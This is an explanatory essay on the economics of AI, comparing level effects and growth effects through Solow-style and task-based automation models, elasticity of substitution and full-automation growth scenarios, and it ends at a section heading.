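# Will AI Raise the Level of Economic Output Once or Its Growth Rate for Good?

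## What is the difference between a higher level of output and a higher growth rate?

Economic growth is the rise over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Its usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of a year's output. Dividing GDP by population gives output per person, a rough guide to average living standards. Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. The steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor all helped to automate parts of the economy, but *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) points out that none of them raised this long-run rate.

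Artificial intelligence may turn out differently. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. AI could also make people a good deal richer over some years or decades, after which growth returns to its old rate. Someone can expect AI to have an enormous effect on the economy and still expect this second outcome. Economists distinguish the two outcomes by asking whether a change raises the level of output or its growth rate.

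### Two shocks to one economy

Suppose an economy's output per person is 100 and grows at 2% a year. If AI makes the economy 10% more productive, with the gain spread evenly over ten years as firms adopt the technology, growth runs at just under 3% for that decade and then returns to 2%. If AI instead adds one percentage point to annual growth permanently, growth stays at 3%.

| Years from now | No AI | 10% gain over ten years | One extra point every year |
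|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 121.9 | 134.1 | 134.4 |
| 25 | 164.1 | 180.5 | 209.4 |
| 50 | 269.2 | 296.1 | 438.4 |

After ten years, the two AI economies have almost the same output. After fifty years, the economy with the extra percentage point of annual growth produces 48% more than the one that got a one-time increase.

The 10% gain is a level effect, a change that moves output to a higher path without changing its long-run growth rate. The decade of 3% growth on the way there is transitional growth, the temporarily faster growth while an economy moves from a lower path to a higher one. The extra point a year is a growth effect, which permanently raises the growth rate. *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (Lucas, 1988), one source of these terms, defines them by the slope of the path: a growth effect changes the slope, while a level effect raises or lowers the path without changing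 the slope.

The difference is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis represent equal percentage increases. Steady growth makes a straight line, and faster growth makes a steeper one. With the level effect, the line is steeper for ten years and then runs parallel to the old one, 10% above it. With the growth effect, the line is permanently steeper, so it keeps moving further from the old one. On an ordinary scale, the level effect can look like a growth effect, because the same 10% gap is worth 12 units of output after ten years and 27 after fifty.

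A third possibility is that the growth rate itself keeps rising. If an economy starts at 2% growth and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every year, it is growing at 7% by year fifty, and its line on the logarithmic scale bends upward. This is usually called explosive growth, though Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, instead define the term as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%.

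A one-time increase in output can leave people better off for decades than a permanent increase in growth. If AI doubled output at once and growth then stayed at 2% a year, people would be richer for about the next seventy years than if AI had instead raised growth to 3%. The size and speed of the gain may therefore matter more to people alive today than whether it changes the level or the growth rate, though that distinction will matter more to their grandchildren.

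*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a level effect. Better lighting made work safer and easier, and productivity grew faster while the bulb spread through workplaces. Once the market was saturated, the bulb stopped contributing directly to growth, but productivity stayed at its higher level. The electric dynamo, by contrast, kept prompting further inventions and new factory layouts, so that one temporary boost to growth overlapped with the next. The paper also discusses the compound microscope, which made research more efficient.

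In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) judge that generative AI has some features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They call the evidence for this "suggestive", whereas their 2025 draft called it "substantial". Either way, a long-lasting boost to growth is not necessarily permanent. In semi-endogenous growth theory, for instance, ideas get harder to find, so a more efficient research process can end up raising only the level of output.

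The dynamo example also complicates the "No AI" column of the table. Jones suggests that American growth may have stayed at 2% because a major new technology arrived every few decades. If so, the old trend is a series of level effects, and AI could be the next one. AI could then raise output by the full 10% and the line on the chart would stay straight, because growth without AI would have fallen below 2%.

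### Why more saving raises growth only for a while

The standard example of a level effect concerns saving, and it shows how much can depend on one assumption about production.

Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, writing in the 1930s and 1940s, assumed that producing a unit of output always takes the same amount of capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. If an economy has capital worth three years' output and saves and invests 9% of its output each year, its capital grows by 9/3 = 3% a year, and output grows at the same rate. If saving rises to 12%, growth rises to 4% and stays there as long as there are idle workers to run the new machines. Saving therefore has a growth effect in this model. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Robert Solow (1987) recalled that this way to raise growth had sounded implausible to him, though he could no longer remember exactly why.

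In 1956 Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, dropped the fixed proportions and let firms combine capital and labour in varying amounts. An equation that links inputs to output in this way is a production function. A common form is

Y = A × K^(1/4) × L^(3/4)

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour, the hours that people work. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured amounts of capital and labour do not account for; better technology raises it. The exponents reflect the roughly three quarters of American national income that went to labour in the data Lucas used, which cover 1909 to 1957.

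If capital and labour both double, so does output. If only capital doubles, output rises from 100 to 119, and adding the same amount of capital again raises it to 132. Capital has diminishing returns, meaning that with the other inputs fixed, each further unit adds less than the one before. This matters for growth because capital is an accumulable input, one that an economy can increase by investing some of its output, and labour is not.

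We can now repeat the saving experiment. Population grows at 1% a year and improving technology raises output per person by 2%, so total output grows at 3%. When saving rises from 9% to 12% of output, capital at first grows at 4%, just as in the older model. But labour and technology grow no faster than before, and capital has only a quarter of the weight in production, so output grows at 3.25%. Because capital is growing faster than output, the same 12% of output adds a smaller percentage to the capital stock each year, and growth slows. Once capital reaches four years' worth of output, new investment adds 12/4 = 3% a year to it, and capital and output both grow at 3% again.

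The economy is then on a balanced growth path, where output, capital and technology each grow at a constant rate. Lucas writes that a thrifty society will be "wealthier than an impatient one, but it will not grow faster." With these exponents, the long-run level of output per person varies with the cube root of the saving rate. Saving has risen by a third, and the cube root of 4/3 is 1.10, so output per person ends up 10% higher than it would have been and still grows at 2%.

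This 10% takes much longer to arrive than the one in the table, and transitional growth can last longer than a career. Growth in output per person jumps to 2.25% when saving rises and is still 2.1% thirty years later, when about half the gain has arrived. Even after a century, output is only 9% above the old path. The pace depends on the model's assumptions. In Lucas's version, where households choose how much to save, the half-life is about eleven years.

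AI can enter this model through TFP (A). A one-time rise of 7.4% in TFP immediately raises output by 7.4%. The extra output leads to more investment, and the larger capital stock eventually raises the gain to 10%, which is again a level effect. To permanently raise growth in output per person by one percentage point, AI would have to make TFP itself grow at 2.25% a year instead of 1.5%. Solow's model doesn't explain what could cause this, because it takes the growth of technology as given.

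AI might also change the production function. The whole argument depends on diminishing returns to capital, which exist because labour cannot grow as fast as capital. Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that when capital replaces labour, automation weakens or removes diminishing returns, and labour stops being the bottleneck. Solow's own paper contains a case in which an economy is so productive, and saves so much, that output per person grows without limit even though technology does not improve. De La Grandville, in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, shows that the saving rate affects permanent growth if the ease of substituting capital for labour exceeds a threshold. How close AI could bring an economy to that threshold depends on how much work still needs people, which is why many economists use task-based models, where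 output comes from many separate tasks, each done by people or machines.

Even specialists confuse level effects with growth effects. Lucas criticized two surveys of poor countries that attributed episodes of rapid growth to the removal of trade barriers. In the standard model, removing an inefficiency raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Removing one that lowers output by 5%, which Lucas considered an enormous amount, adds only half a percentage point a year to growth if the gain takes ten years to arrive, and nothing after that. He used the same reasoning to explain why centrally planned economies grew about as fast as market economies, since their waste lowered the level of output without changing its growth rate. Lucas did not deny that trade and growth are correlated in the data, and he thought the correlation was a real puzzle for the theory.

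### "Permanent" and the evidence of a single decade

In a growth model, a permanent change is one that lasts indefinitely while the model's assumptions stay fixed. No real economy meets those conditions, and even a very long stretch of steady growth may be transitional. Jones breaks down the 2% annual growth of American output per person since the 1950s. Rising education contributed 0.5 percentage points, a growing share of effort going into research 0.7, better use of people and resources 0.3, and a larger share of the population in work 0.2. None of these can rise forever. Only the remaining 0.3 points, which he attributes to population growth and the additional researchers it brings, could continue indefinitely in his theory. On this account, about 85% of the growth came from temporary sources, even though the period looks like a balanced growth path on a chart. Jones himself says the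 split is less certain than the figures suggest, and it depends on a theory in which long-run growth is determined by the number of people looking for ideas.

Ten years of faster growth would reveal little about whether AI has had a level effect or a growth effect, since even seventy years can mislead. In the table, the two effects differ by about 0.2% of output at the end of the first decade. Very high growth rates don't settle the question either. A one-time gain that multiplied output by ten within eight years would push growth above 30% a year, past Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, but it would still be a level effect if growth then fell back to 2%. They list a brief surge from rapid automation, "possibly temporary", among the ways to reach such rates.

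Forecasts for AI often end too early to show whether it raises the level of output once or the growth rate for good. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), American GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, when the scenarios end. That growth could be part of a one-time rise to a higher level of output or the start of permanently faster growth. Moll and Imas advise people to ask first how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, and then work out the growth rate. Twice as rich, for example, means 4.7% a year. This is a good check on careless talk of double-digit growth, but it doesn't show what happens to growth after those fifteen years, and Moll and Imas limit their argument to the next ten to fifteen.

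Central bankers also need to distinguish lasting from temporary gains in productivity, because the two call for different interest rates. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*, Musalem (2026), who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, leaves open whether AI will bring a persistent, possibly permanent, rise in productivity growth. He cites a staff estimate of a 25% chance that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026. The method behind the estimate assumes that the economy switches between periods of fast and slow growth, so even a 100% chance would not have shown that productivity growth had risen permanently.

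Anyone who extends a ten-year forecast has to assume what happens to growth afterwards. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends several published estimates, including one of a 7% gain in output over ten years, or 0.68% a year. The paper assumes that growth returns to its historical rate of 2.07% from 2036 onwards, so output stays 7% above the old path. If the extra growth continued for fifty years instead, output would end up about 40% above the old path, with the same forecast for the first ten years.

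## How much can output rise if AI automates only part of production?

Estimates of the one-time gain in output from AI range from under 2% to a hundredfold increase. Both figures come from task-based models. They differ because they rest on different assumptions about how much work AI takes over and how much the remaining work limits total output.

### Workers, machines and tasks

Joseph Zeira published an early task-based model in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a widely used version in 2018. In these models, an economy or a single industry must carry out a list of tasks to produce anything. On a farm, the list includes tilling the soil and planting the seed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, keep the list fixed and let the methods change. Farmers once tilled by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

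Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever costs less per unit of work. Suppose a lawyer costs $60 an hour and reviews three contracts an hour, or $20 per contract. An AI system that costs $100 an hour and reviews ten contracts an hour costs $10 per contract, so the firm uses the AI. If lawyers' pay fell to $24 an hour, they would cost $8 per contract and the firm would go back to using them. Whether firms automate a task therefore depends on wages and the cost of machines as well as on what machines can do.

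Under this rule, if the AI's cost per contract falls gradually, the firm switches when it reaches $20 and at first saves nothing. The savings come later, as the AI keeps getting cheaper while the lawyer would not have. If the AI instead first becomes available at $10 a contract, the firm saves $10 a contract immediately. Jones and Tonetti prove that across a whole economy, too, the switching itself adds nothing to TFP when automation proceeds smoothly.

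### Why every task can matter

How much a cheaper task helps the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take an economy with two tasks, designing buildings and constructing them. With X units of design and Z units of construction, a standard formula for output is

Y = [½ X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

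At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/X + 1/Z). If both tasks start at 100, output is 100. In this example, AI then increases the amount of design while construction stays the same.

| σ | Design doubles | Design rises tenfold | Design becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 125 | 134 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 182 | 200 |
| 1 | 141 | 316 | no limit |
| 2 | 146 | 433 | no limit |

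When σ is below one, every task is essential, and a limited supply of any one task caps output even if the economy has infinite amounts of all the others. Economists call the tasks that set this cap weak links. When σ is one or more, unlimited design alone makes output unlimited.

The table also shows why experience with small improvements is a poor guide to large ones. In the last column, output varies enormously with σ. When design only doubles, output is between 125 and 146 for every σ from 0.3 to 2, so an economist who saw only that column could easily think σ unimportant.

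Jones illustrates a weak link with matrix inversion. Computers do it very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he also notes that a modern desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

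### Small savings

Economists can estimate the gain from small improvements without knowing σ. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that when an activity in an efficient economy becomes slightly cheaper, TFP rises by the activity's share of total costs times the percentage saved. If work that makes up 5% of costs becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.5%. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast for AI relies on this rule.

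Korinek and colleagues apply it to the middle one of their three scenarios for 2030. Workers earn 60% of national income. AI affects tasks that account for 30% of that pay, and firms use it for 40% of the work in those tasks. Where they use it, the cost of the work falls by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. The gain in TFP is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. The first three numbers multiply to 7.2%, the share of the economy's costs that AI reduces. It makes no difference to this result whether AI replaces the worker or helps the worker go faster, provided the saving is the same.

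The exact answer in their model is 2.9%. They assume σ is 0.5, so as AI makes some work cheaper, that work takes up a smaller share of total costs, and each further 1% cut in its cost raises output by less. With σ at 0.3 the answer would be 2.8%, so the choice of σ barely affects a forecast of this size.

### More machines

As in Solow's model, output eventually rises by more than TFP because people invest part of the extra income. It also does so because automation moves work from people to machines, which requires more machines. Firms compete for the existing machines, which raises their rental price, and the higher return attracts investment.

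In the same 2030 scenario, the rental price of capital is 4.6% higher than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that each 1% rise in this price increases the capital stock by 3%, so the stock is about 14% larger. Capital earns roughly 40% of income, so the additional capital raises output by between 5% and 6%, on top of the 3% from TFP. Together these come close to the paper's figure for GDP, an 8.3% gain.

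Forecasts of TFP and GDP for the same technology can therefore differ by a factor of two or three. The extra output from investment is also a one-time gain as long as people are needed for some essential tasks, because capital then still has diminishing returns.

### What if some work became free?

Hulten's rule fails when cost savings are very large, because they change the cost shares it relies on. Jones and Tonetti therefore consider the most extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes.

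Let X be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and Z the output of all the others. Give them weights a and b, which replace the two halves in the earlier formula, and write e for (1−σ)/σ. The formula then becomes

1/Y^e = a/X^e + b/Z^e

Multiplying both sides by Y^e gives

1 = a(Y/X)^e + b(Y/Z)^e

In a competitive economy, firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output. The first term on the right is therefore s, the share of total costs that goes to the tasks AI will take over. The second term is 1−s, the share that goes to all other tasks.

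Now let X become infinite. If σ is below one, then e is positive and a/X^e falls to zero, so only b/Z^e remains in the first equation. The second equation shows that b/Z^e equals (1−s)/Y^e, where Y is the old level of output. New output divided by old output is therefore

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The weights, which nobody can observe, have dropped out. An economist needs only σ and today's cost share.

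Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.9%.

Their second example is cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. At σ = 0.3 the formula gives a gain of 19%, which they report as 18%. On these assumptions, an unlimited supply of cognitive work would raise output by about as much as nine years of growth at 2%.

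### Where a hundredfold gain comes from

Erdil and Besiroglu use almost the same model and get a far larger number. They suppose that AI cheaply automates 90% of tasks, and they too simplify by treating its productivity on those tasks as infinite. If f is the fraction of tasks left over, output in their model rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

(They write the exponent differently, using ρ = (σ−1)/σ.) With f = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, output rises a hundredfold.

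Most of the gap between 19% and a hundredfold comes from the larger share of automated work, but the formulas also differ. All tasks in Erdil and Besiroglu's model start with equal costs, so automating 90% of them means s = 0.9. Jones and Tonetti's formula then gives a tenfold gain at σ = 0.5. The other factor of ten comes from how the two models treat the people and machines that used to do the automated work.

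Suppose ten tasks have ten workers each, and AI takes over nine of the tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, the ten workers on the last task carry on as before, and output rises tenfold because nine weak links are gone. In Erdil and Besiroglu's, the other ninety workers move to the last task, so ten times as much of it gets done. Since only that task still limits output, output rises a further tenfold, or a hundredfold in total. Moving all inputs to the remaining tasks multiplies the gain by 1/f, whatever the value of σ.

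| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 90% of tasks, inputs stay put | 90% of tasks, all inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

*Each number is new output divided by old output.*

How realistic each assumption about workers is depends on how long ago the automation happened. Soon after AI takes over a task, many of the workers who did it will lack the skills for the remaining jobs. Korinek and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who might find it hard to become an electrician. Over decades, people can retrain and young people can choose other occupations, so leaving all displaced workers out of the calculation understates the gain. In the cognitive-work example, suppose the displaced workers moved into the remaining human jobs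 and did them as well as the people already there. Those jobs would have twice as many workers, and at σ = 0.3 the gain would rise from 19% to 48% without any additional machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, by contrast, overstates the rise in output, because AI needs chips and electricity, which use up some of the inputs that automation frees. Assuming infinite productivity in automated tasks can also exaggerate the rise. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI never supplied more than nine times as much input as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, a modest addition to the human workforce.

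Erdil and Besiroglu also admit that they have no good way to estimate f, and they see no obvious reason within the model why it should be less than 25%. If f is 25% and σ is 0.5, the gain falls from a hundredfold to sixteenfold. That would still be an extraordinary change, but they consider this argument less robust than their others for explosive growth.

### How well do economists know σ?

The exponent in Jones and Tonetti's formula, σ/(1−σ), is 0.43 when σ is 0.3, 1 when σ is 0.5, and 9 when σ is 0.9. It grows without limit as σ approaches one, so modest disagreements about σ lead to very large disagreements about output.

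Jones and Tonetti's own choices are an example. Their January 2026 slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* used σ = 0.5 and found that infinitely productive cognitive work would raise GDP by 50%. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3, and the gain fell to the 19% above. A critical blog post from July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), gives their value as 0.2. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's article that summer put the gain at 19%, with cognitive labour counted as half of all inputs. The formula produces that figure at σ = 0.2. At 0.3 the gain would be 35%, and at 0.5 output would double.

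Economists have few direct estimates of how easily one task substitutes for another (σ), so Jones and Tonetti use the many estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour as an upper bound. When wages rise, firms can shift towards products and methods that rely more on tasks already done by machines, or they can hand more tasks to machines. The capital–labour elasticity includes both responses, while σ includes only the first, so σ should be lower.

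Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues' review of many studies, which arrives at an average capital–labour elasticity of 0.3. Two other papers they cite find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu use another survey, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87, and apply that range directly to tasks. If the upper-bound argument is right, their σ of 0.5 is probably too high. A σ of 0.3 would reduce their hundredfold gain to 27-fold.

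Korinek and colleagues also use 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates exceed one, which would remove the ceiling on output.

Computers provide some evidence against values that high. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50 million times since the 1970s, and the price of computing has collapsed. If σ were above one, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on computing. The share of American business income that goes to information technology did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but it has since fallen to 3.0%, even as computers took on more tasks, which should have raised it. This is good evidence that σ is below one, but it is consistent with both 0.3 and 0.7, and the table shows how much depends on the exact value.

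Even a precise estimate of σ might not be enough to determine how much output can rise, because the formula assumes that σ stays the same from today's economy to one with infinite amounts of some tasks, and all the evidence comes from much smaller changes. Related elasticities may well change as AI spreads. In the model in *AI and Scale* (2026), firms must pay a fixed cost to train AI for a task, and the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above one to below one as automation spreads. That elasticity is different from σ, but its fall is a reason to be careful about applying past estimates of σ to a very different economy.

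### Why even a huge gain is a level effect

If AI took over all cognitive work within a decade and raised output by 50%, it would add about four percentage points a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. Jones and Tonetti call this a "one-time level effect" in their January slides.

Growth can fade even if machines keep improving. Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for a third of costs, and machines then become 10% better at them every year while nothing else in the economy improves. With σ = 0.5, output grows by 3.1% in the first year, 1.5% in the eleventh and 0.6% in the twenty-first. After fifty years growth is below 0.05%, and output is approaching a ceiling 50% above where it started. The machines are still improving by 10% a year, but their work has become so cheap that it makes up almost none of the economy's costs, so further improvement adds very little to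 output. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease. Activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of total spending, and eventually they determine how fast the whole economy grows.

The argument holds only if σ is below one. If σ were exactly one, the automated third would keep its share of costs, and the same machines would add about 3% a year to growth forever.

With σ below one, long-run growth depends on progress in the tasks that AI hasn't taken over. If people's productivity in those tasks keeps growing at 2% a year, output per person returns to 2% growth on a higher path. Growth could also settle below today's rate. Jones and Tonetti work through a case in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%, such as comforting a patient with dementia or running a kindergarten classroom. At σ = 0.3, output rises to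 3.6 times its old level. After that, it grows only as fast as people get better at the last 5%, which they assume in their simulations to be 0.5% a year.

Bayesian Investor objects that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits output, and expects robots that can do general physical work by about 2030, though with other limits on growth after that, such as energy. The disagreement is mainly about which tasks will remain unautomated, and the formula cannot settle it because the set of automated tasks is an input. If machines keep taking over new tasks, each one raises the level of output again.

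## Can automating production alone raise growth permanently?

If machines keep taking over tasks, the one-time gains can add up to steady growth, even if existing machines never improve. Growth can also continue after machines have taken over every task, provided they are cheap enough to build.

### Automation that never stops

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the gain from automation is (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), where f is the share of tasks left to people. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so output quadruples each time that share halves, as long as machines are so plentiful that only the human tasks limit output.

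Suppose the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a rate of x a year. Output per worker then grows at

x/(1−σ)

With x = 1% and σ = 0.5, growth is 2% a year, about the American average. If people also get 0.5% better each year at the tasks they keep, growth is 2.5%. Economists call this improvement a rise in labour-augmenting productivity, because it has the same effect on output as adding workers.

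If x drops to zero, growth falls to 0.5%. If this happens after 70 years, when people do half the tasks they started with, the fourfold gain from automation remains but stops growing.

AI therefore raises growth permanently in this model only if it raises x permanently. An x of 1.5% instead of 1% would add a percentage point to growth for as long as it lasted. If x rose for ten years and then returned to 1%, output would end up at a higher level but its long-run growth rate would be unchanged. If AI replaces older kinds of automation as they run out, x stays at 1% and growth doesn't change. This fits Jones's suggestion that a series of great inventions may have kept American growth from slowing.

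*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) shows in a simulation that this kind of growth can be balanced. No tasks are automated at the start, and firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at about 2%. People end up doing almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because machine work has become so cheap. Wages stay high because of the Baumol effect, which also limits the gain from a single round of automation.

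This balance holds only if automation is the only kind of technical progress. In another simulation, Aghion and colleagues let technology also improve by 2% a year and set the pace of automation to keep capital's share of income constant. Growth then accelerates for 150 years, until they switch automation off. In a third simulation, automation runs for thirty years, pauses for thirty and starts again. Growth rises and falls with it, so a whole generation could mistake transitional growth for a permanent change.

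### How much past growth came from new automation?

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much continuing automation contributed to American productivity. Smooth automation adds nothing to TFP at the moment work switches from people to machines, so they count the later gains from using machines that improve faster than people do. They compare this with new firms such as Apple and Google, which contributed little to growth in their first year and a great deal afterwards.

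To estimate x, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines took over each task, which no statistical agency records. They used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool in which a language model searches for sources and writes up the results. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated which of them machines did at different dates, splitting partly automated tasks into smaller ones. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the human share shrank by about 1.7% a year.

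Jones and Tonetti calculate from official data that labour-augmenting productivity grew by 2.3% a year. With σ at 0.3, automation contributed 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 percentage points of growth a year, so people getting better at their tasks and all other progress together contributed −0.1 points. From this they infer that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

They then suppose that firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks already automated. Through the Baumol effect, those tasks' share of costs would have fallen almost to zero. TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been about 1.0 percentage point lower than the actual 1.2% a year, a reduction of 87% when calculated from unrounded figures.

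With σ at 0.1 the loss is 57%, and with σ at 0.5 it is 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen. All three are minimum estimates, assuming that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They also assume that machines would have improved just as fast without new automation, though inventors would presumably have turned to other things.

The language model's dates matter more than σ. If the true automation rate was half the model's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti don't give a figure for lost growth in this case, but capital earns less than half of income, so the loss guaranteed by a 0.1-point lead is under 0.05 points a year, or less than 5% of TFP growth. In their January draft, they called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

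The headline number has also changed considerably. The January draft put the loss at "essentially all" TFP growth, and Jones and Tonetti's slides at the time used a σ of 0.5. A summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. The 87% figure dates from March.

Even if the 87% estimate is right, it applies to past growth in the United States. It supports the idea that continuing automation can sustain growth for seventy years, but a permanent acceleration would need a higher x than in the past. Bayesian Investor expects a higher x, and objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI systems that can learn many different tasks. In the computer industry, the human share of tasks shrank by about 4% a year between 1987 and 2017, so a higher rate is possible for at least a few decades.

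### When machines do everything

Once machines can do every task, including building more machines, growth no longer depends on finding new tasks to automate. Twice as many machines produce twice as much output, because there is no fixed supply of labour to cause diminishing returns. Output is

Y = B × K

where K is capital and B is the output that a dollar of capital produces in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at

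sB − δ

Apart from the allowance for wear, this is Harrod and Domar's formula. Their economy needed idle workers to run the new machines, but here machines do that work too, so growth can last without any improvement in technology. A higher saving rate now raises the growth rate permanently.

How fast the economy grows depends on what a machine worker costs. Imagine one that produces $100,000 of output a year, and let its price include the buildings and equipment it uses. With s at 25% and δ at 5%, the results are:

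| Price of the machine worker | B | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0.20 | 0% |
| $345,000 | 0.29 | about 2% |
| $200,000 | 0.50 | 7.5% |
| $100,000 | 1.00 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 2.00 | 45% |

At $345,000, an economy could automate everything and still grow no faster than the United States does now. Above $500,000, machines wear out faster than their own output can replace them. People's work then still limits output, so even full automation can only raise output to a higher level, where it stops growing.

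Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey models of this kind in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, even if people still did all the research, unless the economy saves almost nothing or B is very low. They interpret B as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu also explain why full automation may come even if robots never get cheaper. As wages rise, a robot at a fixed price becomes a better purchase. In their model, firms start building robots once capital per worker, multiplied by labour's share of income and divided by capital's share, exceeds the price of a robot. They put American capital at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, which is about $424,000 of capital per worker. If labour earns 70% of income, a robot that could do any job would be worth building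 at any price up to just under $1 million.

Robots can be profitable at that price but still much too expensive to sustain growth by themselves. If capital is worth about three years' output and earns 30% of income, it returns 10 cents per dollar each year. B would then be 0.1, half of what the economy in the table's example needs to replace worn-out machines.

If technology does improve, full automation makes growth explosive. Aghion and colleagues show that the growth rate becomes g + sB − δ, where g is the rate at which B rises. If B starts at 1 and rises by 2% a year, growth begins at 22% and reaches 47% after 35 years. Human researchers could produce all of that 2% annual improvement.

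An economy may start to behave this way before machines do everything. If firms automate tasks faster than investment supplies machines, people and machines work on the same tasks, and an extra machine is then as useful as extra workers. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which automation depends on a growing stock of data and speeds itself up. As long as saving doesn't shrink to zero, the model economy reaches full automation at a definite date, and its output becomes infinite in finite time.

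### What would a machine worker cost?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost in 2023, in a model with fixed technology where AI workers and people are interchangeable. Labour of both kinds has a weight of 0.7 in production and other capital 0.3. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

With saving at 20% of output, the limit is about $15,000, which is also their estimate of what an AI worker would cost if its software were as efficient as the human brain. They assume the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and price the computer chips and electricity needed to match it.

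This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is within the range they cite, an AI worker costs $150,000 and their equations give growth of about 6% a year. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the best humanoid robots at about $100,000. Adding one to each AI worker would reduce growth from 30% to about 7%, and subtracting 5 percentage points for wear would leave about 2%.

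Costs should fall, however. Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence that the price of a given amount of computing halves about every two and a half years, or falls tenfold in little more than eight. Developers can copy their best AI system as often as they like, and AI need not stop at human ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that robot prices would also fall as production expanded, and that the number of robots could double within months even if their own earnings had to pay for all the new ones. These are reasons to expect a high B eventually, but they rely on better technology or experience in production, which a model with fixed technology leaves out.

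Saving matters most when machines are expensive. At B = 0.29, growth stops if the saving rate falls from 25% to 17%, while at B = 1 even 6% is enough for some growth. Automation could itself reduce saving, because workers who lose income have less to invest. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which owners of machines save enough to pay for further automation without workers' savings. In the paper's model, further automation can bring an economy closer to breakaway even if output falls slightly, because automation shifts income towards those owners.

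Erdil and Besiroglu also take seriously the worry that more machine workers would only produce more of the same. Twice as many people with twice as much equipment can make twice as many goods, but each person is no richer. Without new inventions, living standards could rise a hundredfold only if each person wanted a hundred times as much of what existing technology can produce. They reply that the richest people already consume vastly more than the average person with the same technology, so average consumption could rise a lot before new products become necessary.

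### If some tasks always stay with people

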